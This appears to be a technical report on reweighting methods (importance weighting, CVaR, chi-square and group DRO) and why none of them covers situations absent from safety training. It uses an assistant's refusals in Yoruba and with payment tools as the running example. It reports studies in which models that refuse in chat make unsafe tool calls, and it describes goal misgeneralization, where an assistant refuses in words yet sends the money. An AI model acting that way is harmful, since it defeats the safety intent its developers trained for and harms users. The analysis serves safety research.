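# Reweighting Training Data and the Distribution Shifts That Deployed AI Meets

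## Training data, deployment and what reweighting means

Reweighting means changing how much each example counts in training a machine-learning model, without adding new examples. Ordinary training treats all examples alike, so a model can reach a low average error while doing badly on a small part of its data, such as the patients of one hospital or the speakers of one language. Reweighting gives that part more influence. Statisticians have long corrected unrepresentative surveys in the same way. Machine-learning researchers use reweighting to make models robust, meaning that they keep performing well when conditions change.

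An AI assistant meets new conditions once it is released. Suppose a company has trained a chat assistant to refuse harmful requests, and it reliably declines to explain how to move money out of a client's account without approval. The company's examples of good refusals were all conversations, nearly all in English. Now a user makes the same request in Yoruba, a Nigerian language that appears in none of the examples. Or a bank connects the assistant to its payment system, so the assistant can also make the transfer itself. Will it still refuse? If the company worries that it won't, would it help to put more weight on the training examples where the assistant did worst?

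Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, but 43.9% in languages with very little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Neither team examined the models' safety data, so it is unclear how much of these gaps in behavior comes from gaps in the training examples.

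### Loss, distributions and support

A distribution assigns probabilities to the situations a model might face. A situation consists of an input $x$ (a user's message, the preceding context and the available tools) and the correct output $y$ (such as a refusal or a helpful answer). The training examples come from a distribution $P$, and the situations the model encounters in use come from a distribution $Q$.

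The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number for how bad the output of model $f$ is when $y$ was correct. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. On that scale a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.9 to about 41%. What a developer would like to make small is the expected loss, or risk:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

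Developers have only a finite sample from $P$, so they minimize the average loss over their $n$ examples instead. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training. Each example has weight $1/n$. Reweighting swaps those equal weights for others:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Methods differ in how they choose the $w_i$, but the sum always runs over the same $n$ examples.

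Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes its effect as an extra term, $R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$. More examples from $P$ give a better estimate of $R_P$ but no information about the size of $\Delta$, which depends on how the two distributions are related.

An important property of a distribution is its support, the set of situations to which it gives more than zero probability. (For continuous data, where any single point has probability zero, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the standard refinement that a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability.) Deployment may stay inside the training support or extend beyond it. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing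 Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, argue that deployment now more often extends beyond it, because of biases in how people collect data. Their example is a class with several subclasses, some of which are missing from the training set.

For conversations, it is more useful to define the support by the process that produced the training examples than by the list of training sentences, because almost every message a user types is new, word for word, and would fall outside that list. If the process yielded English chat requests of many kinds, a newly worded English request is inside the support and a Yoruba request is outside it. How finely to divide situations remains a matter of judgment, and a coarse division can make the support look larger than it is.

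A kind of request can be inside the support of $P$ but too rare to appear in the training sample. If its probability is one in a million, a sample of 100,000 examples will contain no instance of it about 90% of the time. When the sample contains none, a training procedure that uses only the sample can do no more for that request than for one with probability zero.

### Three kinds of shift

Deployment can change the proportions of familiar inputs. If an assistant's Swahili traffic goes from 1% to 40%, its training data may still include every kind of message it receives.

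Deployment can also change the relation between an input and the correct output, which researchers call concept shift. The same question about the maximum dose of a sedative should get a direct answer on a hospital's internal system and perhaps a careful one on a homework app for children.

And deployment can bring inputs that training never included at all, like the Yoruba request or the payment tool.

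The textbook term "covariate shift" covers both changed proportions and unseen inputs, since in either case the distribution of $x$ changes and the rule connecting $x$ to $y$ does not. This grouping is unhelpful for reweighting, because a developer can raise the weight of Swahili examples but has no Yoruba examples to reweight.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, keep the cases apart by splitting a model's loss of performance into three parts. Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ if the training relation between input and output holds, and $r_Q(x)$ the same under the deployment relation. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are reasonably common in both places. Then

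$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large when deployment has more of the familiar inputs that the model already handled badly. The middle term is large when the correct output for familiar inputs has changed. The last term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

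They illustrate this with a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. If the first term accounts for most of the drop, they suggest reweighting the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland's population. If the middle term does, the remedy is new labeled data or additional features that explain why similar people have different employment outcomes in the two states. If the last term does, someone has to survey the groups in Maryland that are missing from the West Virginia data.

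The comparison in the middle term must stay on shared inputs because, where training has no inputs, there is no training relation to compare with. As Chen and Xia point out, a distribution fixes the probability of an output given an input only up to sets of inputs with probability zero. On such a set, these conditional probabilities can take any value without altering the distribution. Safety data with no Yoruba requests therefore cannot show whether the right response to one has changed since safety training.

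Real shifts usually mix all of these. If the company launched its assistant in Nigeria, some users would write in Yoruba, the mix of topics in English messages would differ, and local law would change the right answer to some questions about banking. Even a shift that researchers design to be simple can come out mixed. In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) built biased training sets by picking examples to distort the relation between chosen features and the outcome, but this also changed the proportions of the inputs and of the outcomes. They cite an older result that reweighting can correct for selection that depended only on the input. If selection depended on the output or on the relation between the two, the biased sample does not contain enough information to recover the truth.

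### Pretraining and safety training

"Absent from training" is ambiguous for a language model because developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Zhao describes that collection as a mixture of many distributions, usually opaque to outsiders. Safety training comes afterwards and uses a much narrower set of data. Developers collect prompts and model responses, and people or other models judge which responses are better. Developers then adjust the model to favor those responses, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the standard formulation, the reward for good responses and the penalty for drift are both averaged over the prompts in the safety data, so neither applies directly to kinds of prompts missing from that data.

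The two stages therefore have different supports. Pretraining text will include some Yoruba and plenty of code that calls other programs, while the safety data may have neither. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that when it trained Claude 4, most of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without any tool use. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes both pretraining text and safety supervision as scarce in African languages. For refusals, the support of the safety data matters most, because developers use that data to show the model what to refuse.

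### A small safety dataset

Suppose the company's safety data consist of chat in three languages, and that after ordinary training the losses are as follows.

| Group | Share of safety data | Average loss | Contribution to overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 90% | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| French chat | 9% | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Swahili chat | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Yoruba chat | 0% | unknown | none |
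| Tool use, any language | 0% | unknown | none |

The overall loss of 0.126 looks respectable even though the loss on Swahili is nine times the loss on English, because Swahili contributes only about 7% of the total. Halving the Swahili loss would lower the overall loss by 0.0045, the same amount as reducing the English loss from 0.1 to 0.095. ERM treats these two improvements as equal, although Swahili speakers would surely prefer the first.

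If the traffic then shifts to 50% English, 10% French and 40% Swahili, the same model's expected loss rises to 0.44, three and a half times what it was. Reweighting is meant to prevent this kind of increase by making Swahili count for more during training.

The dataset has no examples for the Yoruba and tool-use rows, so the company can't raise their weight. It also can't use this dataset to measure the model's loss on Yoruba requests, which is perhaps 0.2 or 2.

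### The right behavior for the wrong goal

A model can also have a low loss and still have learned the wrong goal. Suppose a commuter who is new to a city finds her way out of the station each morning by following the crowd. This works every day until she gets off at a different station, where the crowd is heading for a connecting train, and she confidently follows it to a platform. She meant to reach the exit, but she had learned a proxy goal, following the crowd, which calls for nearly the same behavior in the situations she practiced in and different behavior elsewhere.

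Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations where it departs from the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions: the system performs optimally by the training objective on the training distributions, and on new distributions it performs optimally by some other objective and very badly by the intended one. Competence separates this from a capability problem, such as an assistant writing garbled Yoruba. An assistant that fluently refuses in Yoruba to send money and then sends it anyway may have learned to produce refusals instead of avoiding harm, two goals that chat data alone would hardly tell apart.

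### What counts as covering a shift

A model can happen to do well under a given shift, so good performance there is not enough to show that the training method protects against it. In this report, a method covers a shift if the method itself provides either a guarantee or a training signal for the new situations. A guarantee is a bound on the loss in those situations that follows from stated assumptions. A method provides a training signal if the quantity it minimizes depends on the model's behavior in those situations.

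The small dataset shows both. The guarantee against changed proportions is that if no group's expected loss exceeds 0.9, no mixture of the three groups can exceed 0.9 either, as long as each group keeps its internal makeup. There is a training signal for a kind of situation if changing the model's behavior there, and nowhere else, changes the training loss. Improving the Swahili responses lowers the loss, though only slightly under ERM, while improving the Yoruba responses or the tool calls leaves it at exactly 0.126. Minimizing a training loss leaves behavior unconstrained wherever the training distribution has zero probability, which *Adaptive Block Diffusion* (2026) proves for one class of language models.

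Guarantees depend on their assumptions. For example, a developer might assume that translating a request never changes whether the model should refuse it. The English examples are then relevant to Yoruba, but only because of that assumption, so someone has to defend it.

A model may still behave well in situations its training data don't cover. The same network produces its behavior in both cases, so improving Swahili refusals may well improve Yoruba ones, and pretraining may have supplied knowledge that the safety data lack. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied this carry-over using refusal directions, patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change how often it refuses. Directions from languages in which the model already refused fairly well worked broadly in other languages, while those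 from languages in which it refused poorly did not work reliably anywhere. If a company finds that its assistant refuses well in Yoruba, that is useful evidence about that assistant, but the training method doesn't guarantee the same behavior in the next version or in another language.

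## How reweighting methods compute their weights

Importance weighting computes its weights from a sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives extra weight to the training examples, or groups of examples, on which the model currently has a high loss, so it needs no such sample.

It helps to scale the weights to average 1 over the training distribution. ERM then gives every example a weight of 1, and an example with a weight of 40 counts forty times as much as it would under ERM. Dividing by $n$ turns these weights into the $w_i$ that sum to 1.

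### Importance weighting

Suppose the company expects the same shift as before, to 50% English, 10% French and 40% Swahili. Swahili's share rises from 1% to 40%, so each Swahili example should get a weight of 40. Each French example should get a weight of $0.10/0.09 \approx 1.11$, and each English one $0.50/0.90 \approx 0.56$. With these weights, the average loss on the old data is $0.05 + 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.44$, which equals the expected loss under the new traffic.

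The weight is a density ratio, the probability density of an input in deployment divided by its density in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive importance weighting by assuming that the relation between input and correct output, $p(y \mid x)$, is the same in training and deployment.

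$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)] = \int \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The training density cancels, so minimizing the weighted training loss minimizes an estimate of the deployment loss. The cancellation works only if $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is above zero wherever $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is.

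Nobody knows these densities for something like chat messages. A developer could estimate the two separately and divide, but a small error in the denominator can change the weight a lot. If the company estimated Swahili's training share at 0.5% instead of 1%, the weight would double to 80. Developers more commonly train a classifier to tell the two sources of inputs apart.

1. Collect $n_{\text{train}}$ training inputs and $n_{\text{test}}$ inputs from deployment. The deployment inputs don't need correct outputs attached.
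2. Train a classifier to estimate $\pi(x)$, the probability that input $x$ came from the deployment sample.
3. Convert that probability into a weight, $w(x) = \dfrac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{test}}} \cdot \dfrac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$.
4. Train the model on the weighted loss.

The third step applies Bayes' rule, which *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) writes out. The odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ equal the density ratio multiplied by $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the first factor undoes that multiplication. Suppose the company has 10,000 safety examples, 100 of them in Swahili, and logs 2,000 user messages, 800 of them in Swahili. A good classifier gives a Swahili message an 800/900 probability of coming from the user logs, or odds of 8. Multiplying by 10,000/2,000 gives 40, as before.

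The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than guessing the right source. If it returned 0.95 for Swahili instead of 0.89, the weight would be 95. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that this popular approach had no end-to-end theoretical guarantee. They prove one for estimating an average over the deployment distribution with a logistic regression classifier, assuming that both densities belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions). Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. Fewer samples may be enough in practice.

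Classifiers can also rely on irrelevant differences between the samples. If every logged message carried a new timestamp format, a classifier could separate the two samples perfectly, and every training example would get a weight of zero even though timestamps have nothing to do with refusals. To avoid this, *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) has developers write simple yes-or-no functions for the properties they expect to shift, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and estimates the ratio on those properties alone. Weighting by language, as in the company's case, is the same idea. *Mandoline* uses the weights to predict a model's performance in deployment, and its predictions were up to three times as accurate as those of standard importance weighting.

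Even correct weights can cause problems if some are large. In the example, Swahili makes up 1% of the data but contributes 0.36 of the total loss of 0.44, so the result depends heavily on which 100 Swahili examples the company happens to have. Statisticians often measure this problem with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. Here the 10,000 weighted examples are equivalent to about 610 unweighted ones.

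The weights may have no upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs with density $-\log x$. Training covers the whole interval, but the weight, which is the ratio of deployment density to training density, grows without bound near zero.

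Kimura and Hino describe two milder versions of the weights. One raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a weight of 40 becomes 6.3. The other divides the deployment density by a mixture of the training and deployment densities. With an equal mixture, 40 becomes 1.95 and no weight can exceed 2. Both versions make training more stable, but they make the weighted training loss a biased estimate of the deployment loss. Liu and colleagues use the mixture only as an intermediate step, because a bounded ratio is easier to estimate. They cap the estimate, then convert it back into the ordinary ratio.

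Fang and colleagues describe a circular dependency that arises with deep networks. Estimating good weights for complex inputs requires good features, which come from a trained network, but training the network requires the weights. Dynamic importance weighting gets around this by estimating weights for each small batch of data from the current network's losses or internal features, then using them to update the network. It can also handle a changed relation between input and output by using the ratio of the joint densities of $x$ and $y$, but then the developer needs some deployment examples with correct outputs.

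### Training for the worst case

What if the company can't say what its traffic will look like? DRO replaces the single deployment distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of candidates and minimizes the worst expected loss among them:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them includes implausible ones that ample data would rule out. Later researchers therefore started from a reference distribution, usually the training data, and included every distribution within a maximum distance of it, called the radius. A larger radius makes the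 result more cautious. At radius zero, only the training distribution remains and DRO is equivalent to ERM.

The simplest case limits how large any single weight can be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ allows any weights that average 1 and do not exceed $1/\alpha$. The weighted loss is largest when the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses each get weight $1/\alpha$ and the rest get zero, so CVaR is the mean loss over that fraction.

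In the company's data, treat every example as having the average loss of its language. The worst 10% then consists of all the Swahili and French examples. Each gets a weight of 10, each English example gets 0, and the result is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.09 \times 0.3}{0.10} = 0.36$$

compared with an overall average of 0.126. (Real losses vary within a language, so the true worst 10% would include some hard English examples and its mean would be higher.) The value 0.36 bounds the loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the training distribution. It doesn't bound the loss on Swahili, which is 0.9, because Swahili is only 1% of the data. To cover a group that small the company would have to set $\alpha$ to 1%.

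English examples have a positive probability in training but zero probability in this worst case. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls this suppressing. The reverse is popping, in which something with zero probability in training has a positive probability in the worst case. CVaR rules out popping because its weights can only multiply existing training examples. Other uncertainty sets, such as those based on Wasserstein distance, allow it.

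Developers don't have to search over weights to compute CVaR. It also equals

$$\inf_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold and only losses above it count. At a threshold of 0.2, French exceeds it by 0.1 and Swahili by 0.7, so the expression is $0.2 + 10 \times (0.009 + 0.007) = 0.36$. At 0 it would be 1.26 and at 0.5 it would be 0.54, and no threshold gives less than 0.36. With this form, a developer can lower the loss by adjusting the model and the threshold together.

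Large models train on small random batches, which biases DRO's estimate of the worst-case loss. In a batch of 64 examples from the company's data, there is about an even chance that none is in Swahili, and the worst 10% of that batch then looks less bad than the worst 10% of the whole dataset. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that for CVaR this bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for batches of size $n$. In their image experiments, the bias was negligible even with batches of 10. Their method computes the worst-case weights within each batch and uses them for a training step. For CVaR, this means training on the highest losses in the batch. The method needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that go through the full dataset at every step.

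### Balls defined by an f-divergence

A weight cap is a blunt limit: up to the cap any weight is free, and beyond it none is allowed. An f-divergence instead charges more the further the weights move away from 1. Choose a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$. (The name's $f$ is this function, written $\phi$ here because $f$ is already the model.) For a candidate distribution $Q$, let $w(x,y)$ be its density divided by that of the training distribution $P$. Then

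$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi(w)]$$

If $Q$ and $P$ are the same, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. Setting $\phi(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $\phi(t) = t\log t - t + 1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. CVaR also fits the definition, with a $\phi$ that is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite above that.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study training against every distribution within a radius $\rho$:

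$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q:\, D_\phi(Q\|P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The inner problem looks for the worst weights, subject to two constraints: they must average 1 and their divergence must not exceed $\rho$. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price to each constraint, $\eta$ for the first and $\lambda$ for the second. Once the prices are in place, each example's weight $t$ can be chosen separately, by maximizing $t(\ell - \eta) - \lambda\phi(t)$. Write $\phi^*(s) = \sup_t\{st - \phi(t)\}$ for what mathematicians call the conjugate of $\phi$. Averaging over the examples and choosing the best prices gives the dual form:

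$$\sup_{Q:\, D_\phi(Q\|P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \eta} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda\,\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\rho + \eta \Big\}$$

The search is now over two numbers instead of one weight per example. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole problem is also convex.

High-loss examples also get more weight because the maximization is done separately for each example. The penalty $\lambda\phi(t)$ for a given weight $t$ is the same for every example, but the gain from it grows with the example's loss, so an example with a higher loss never gets a lower weight. With the chi-square divergence, the weight is $1 + (\ell-\eta)/\lambda$, or zero if that is negative, so it rises linearly with the loss. With the KL divergence, it is $\exp((\ell-\eta)/\lambda)$, which rises much more steeply for the highest-loss examples.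 *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies KL balls to the training of language models on human preferences.

For the chi-square divergence, the company can calculate the worst-case loss by hand. If the radius $\rho$ is small enough that no weight falls to zero, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. The losses have a mean of 0.126 and a standard deviation of about 0.097, so a radius of 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 0.22. The weights that produce this loss are about 0.73 for English, 2.8 for French and 9.0 for Swahili, which correspond to traffic that is 66% English, 25% French and 9% Swahili.

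Because these weights hold only for the current model, the algorithm recomputes the losses at every training step, finds the new worst-case weights and uses the weighted gradient to update the parameters. The Swahili weight falls as the Swahili loss falls.

The method uses only an example's loss, not its language, but it can still balance groups that nobody has labeled. Duchi and Namkoong show this for estimating a mean. Suppose 90% of a population clusters around 0 and 10% around 10. The ordinary squared-error estimate is 1. Under CVaR, the estimate moves to 5 as $\alpha$ goes to zero, because 5 minimizes the larger of the two groups' errors.

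A high loss can also come from a bad label, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone whether an example is rare and important or just wrong. If an annotator marked a harmful answer as the correct one, a good model will have a high loss on that example, and DRO will give the example extra weight. Robust statistics usually does the opposite and reduces the influence of outliers. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of its estimators come from optimizing for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst.

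More protection also takes more data. In Duchi and Namkoong's analysis, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in minimizing the worst-case loss with $n$ examples shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for the chi-square divergence, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. For a more permissive divergence that grows like $t^{1.5}$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many.

### Group DRO

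A ball around the training data contains many strange distributions, such as one made up mostly of the few messages with the most typing errors. If the company already knows which kinds of shift it fears, it can restrict the set to those. In group DRO the training data consist of $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them. The objective of Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, is

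$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)] \;=\; \min_f \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

where the $q_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group. For the company the worst-group loss is 0.9, from Swahili. The size of a group doesn't enter into it, so Swahili would matter just as much if it were 0.1% of the data.

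An obvious algorithm would train at each step on whichever group is currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this type unstable in some settings, so they change the group weights gradually. They start from equal weights and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\gamma\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\gamma$ is a step size.
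3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by the new $q_g$.

With a step size of 1, a single update to all three languages at once multiplies their equal weights of one third by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ for English, $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ for French and $e^{0.9} \approx 2.46$ for Swahili. Dividing each result by their sum gives weights of about 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50, so half of the training signal now comes from Swahili, which makes up 1% of the data.

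Five such updates would bring Swahili's weight to about 0.94 if the losses stayed fixed, but they change as the model learns. Suppose that after the first update the Swahili loss drops to 0.2, the French loss stays at 0.3 and the English loss rises slightly to 0.12. The next update changes the weights to about 0.21 for English, 0.30 for French and 0.49 for Swahili. French now has the highest loss, and its weight has started to grow.

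For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the averaged model approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them the evidence is empirical. The time needed for a pass through the data differs by less than 5% from that of ordinary training.

The company could instead fix the weights at the start, for example by giving every language an equal share, but this may not lead to the group DRO solution. With convex losses, some set of fixed weights does lead to it, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem anyway. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample. In a simplified version, a model has only three possible settings. The first gives losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, the second gives 1 and 0, and the third gives 0.6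 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But under any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, while the third has 0.6, so minimizing the weighted average never selects the third.

The group weights also have little effect if the model fits its training data perfectly, because every group's training loss is then near zero, even if its loss on new examples is high. Models are especially likely to overfit small groups in this way, so Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With 10,000 examples in total and $C=1$, this adds 0.01 for English, 0.03 for French and 0.10 for Swahili.

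### What the developer must supply

The table shows how much one example in each language counts under each method, using the losses from before any retraining.

| Method | English | French | Swahili | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.126 |
| Importance weighting, traffic of 50/10/40 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 40 | 0.44 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 0.22 |
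| Group DRO, after one update | 0.25 | 3.1 | 50 | 0.56 |
| Group DRO, all weight on the worst group | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.9 |

Each row measures the same model against a different mix of languages, so a larger number in the last column doesn't mean a worse method. The relevant mix depends on what the company knows.

Importance weighting requires a sample of test inputs, which for a deployed model are the inputs users will send. A company has none before launch, although it might use logs from a similar product. It can collect them after launch, but the weights will fit only the traffic from the period when they were collected.

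The developer has to choose the function $\phi$ and the radius $\rho$ for an f-divergence ball, or the fraction $\alpha$ for CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose these in general an open question, but offer two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data by outcome into five groups, hold out a fifth of each, and pick the settings that minimize the highest loss among the held-out parts. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation that does worse than average. Both use variation in the available data as a stand-in for unseen shifts.

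Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the messages the deployed model receives. Sagawa and colleagues choose groups using prior knowledge of what might mislead the model. For bird photographs, they combine bird type with background, because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. A poor choice of groups can hide the problem. If the company grouped its data by topic instead of language, and Swahili made up 1% of every topic, each group would have a loss of about 0.126. The group weights would stay equal, so the Swahili examples would count no more than they do under ERM.

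## Why no reweighting covers situations absent from training

Suppose two assistants respond identically to everything in the training distribution, but only one of them is safe in Yoruba. No choice of weights helps the company pick the safe one. This is true of every method described so far, and the proof is short.

### Two assistants with the same score

Let $f$ and $g$ be models that give the same output for every input in the training support, and let $w(x,y) \ge 0$ be any weights. Then

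$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell(f(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell(g(x),y)] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w\,\big(\ell(f(x),y) - \ell(g(x),y)\big)\big] = 0$$

The models $f$ and $g$ have the same loss on every situation in the support, and situations outside it have probability zero, so the two models have the same weighted loss for every choice of weights. DRO takes the largest weighted loss over a set of allowed weights, so this maximum is also the same for both. This remains true when the weights depend on the model, as in group DRO, because two models with the same training losses get the same weights.

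Suppose both of the company's assistants have the losses from the earlier table in English, French and Swahili. When someone makes a harmful request in Yoruba, the first assistant gives the correct refusal a probability of 82%, for a loss of 0.2. The second gives it 14%, for a loss of 2. Both score 0.126 under ERM, 0.36 under CVaR and 0.9 under group DRO. If a fifth of the company's traffic is in Yoruba, their expected losses in use will differ by 0.36.

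Factors such as the pretrained network the company starts from or the order of the examples determine which of the two it ends up with. A larger weight on Swahili may also improve Yoruba refusals, but only by accident.

This limit applies to learning methods in general. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study learners that see the correct label for every input in one region and must then label all inputs correctly. If two candidate rules agree on the observed region but differ elsewhere, any learner receives the same data under both, so it must return the same answer and be wrong in one of the two cases. They prove that for any set of more than two candidate rules and any amount of training data, some division of inputs into observed and unobserved makes learning fail for at least one rule. A guarantee must therefore specify the division it covers. For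 example, a proof that a model trained on short additions can solve long ones doesn't carry over to other kinds of shift.

They also give an example of a learner that succeeds without having the evidence. The true rule is to answer "no" to every number, and each alternative answers "yes" to exactly one number. Any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many alternatives possible, but a learner that tries "always no" first is right from the start. Similarly, an assistant that generalizes correctly to Yoruba may do so because something about the network or its pretraining favors the safe version, even though the safety data don't rule out the unsafe one.

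### Four ways the supports can differ

Fang and colleagues work out what this means for importance weighting, sorting shifts by how the training support relates to the deployment support. The second column gives an example for the company, whose safety data cover English, French and Swahili.

| Relation between the supports | Languages in deployment | Weighted training loss |
|---|---|---|
| They match | English, French, Swahili | equals the true loss |
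| Training is wider | English, French | equals the true loss |
| Deployment is wider | English, French, Swahili, Yoruba | too low |
| They partly overlap | English, Swahili, Yoruba | too low |

Their first theorem covers the first two rows. With exact weights, the weighted training loss equals the deployment loss for any model, because of the cancellation shown earlier. If the training data includes situations that never occur in deployment, those examples get a weight of zero.

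Their second theorem covers the other two rows. It splits the deployment loss into a part from situations that training shares and a part from situations that it lacks:

$$R_Q(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell(f(x),y)]}_{\text{shared with training}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{absent from training}\}\big]}_{>\,0}$$

The weighted training loss contains only the first part. If the loss is always above zero, as the logarithmic loss used here is, the second part is positive and the weighted loss is too low for every model. Suppose deployment is 40% English, 10% French, 30% Swahili and 20% Yoruba. The weighted training loss is $0.04 + 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.34$ for both assistants, but the true loss is 0.38 for the first and 0.74 for the second.

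In this example the weights average 0.8 over the training data instead of 1. A developer who rescales them to average 1 gets 0.425, which is the expected loss on the traffic that isn't in Yoruba. As an estimate of the loss on all traffic, 0.425 is too high for the first assistant and too low for the second.

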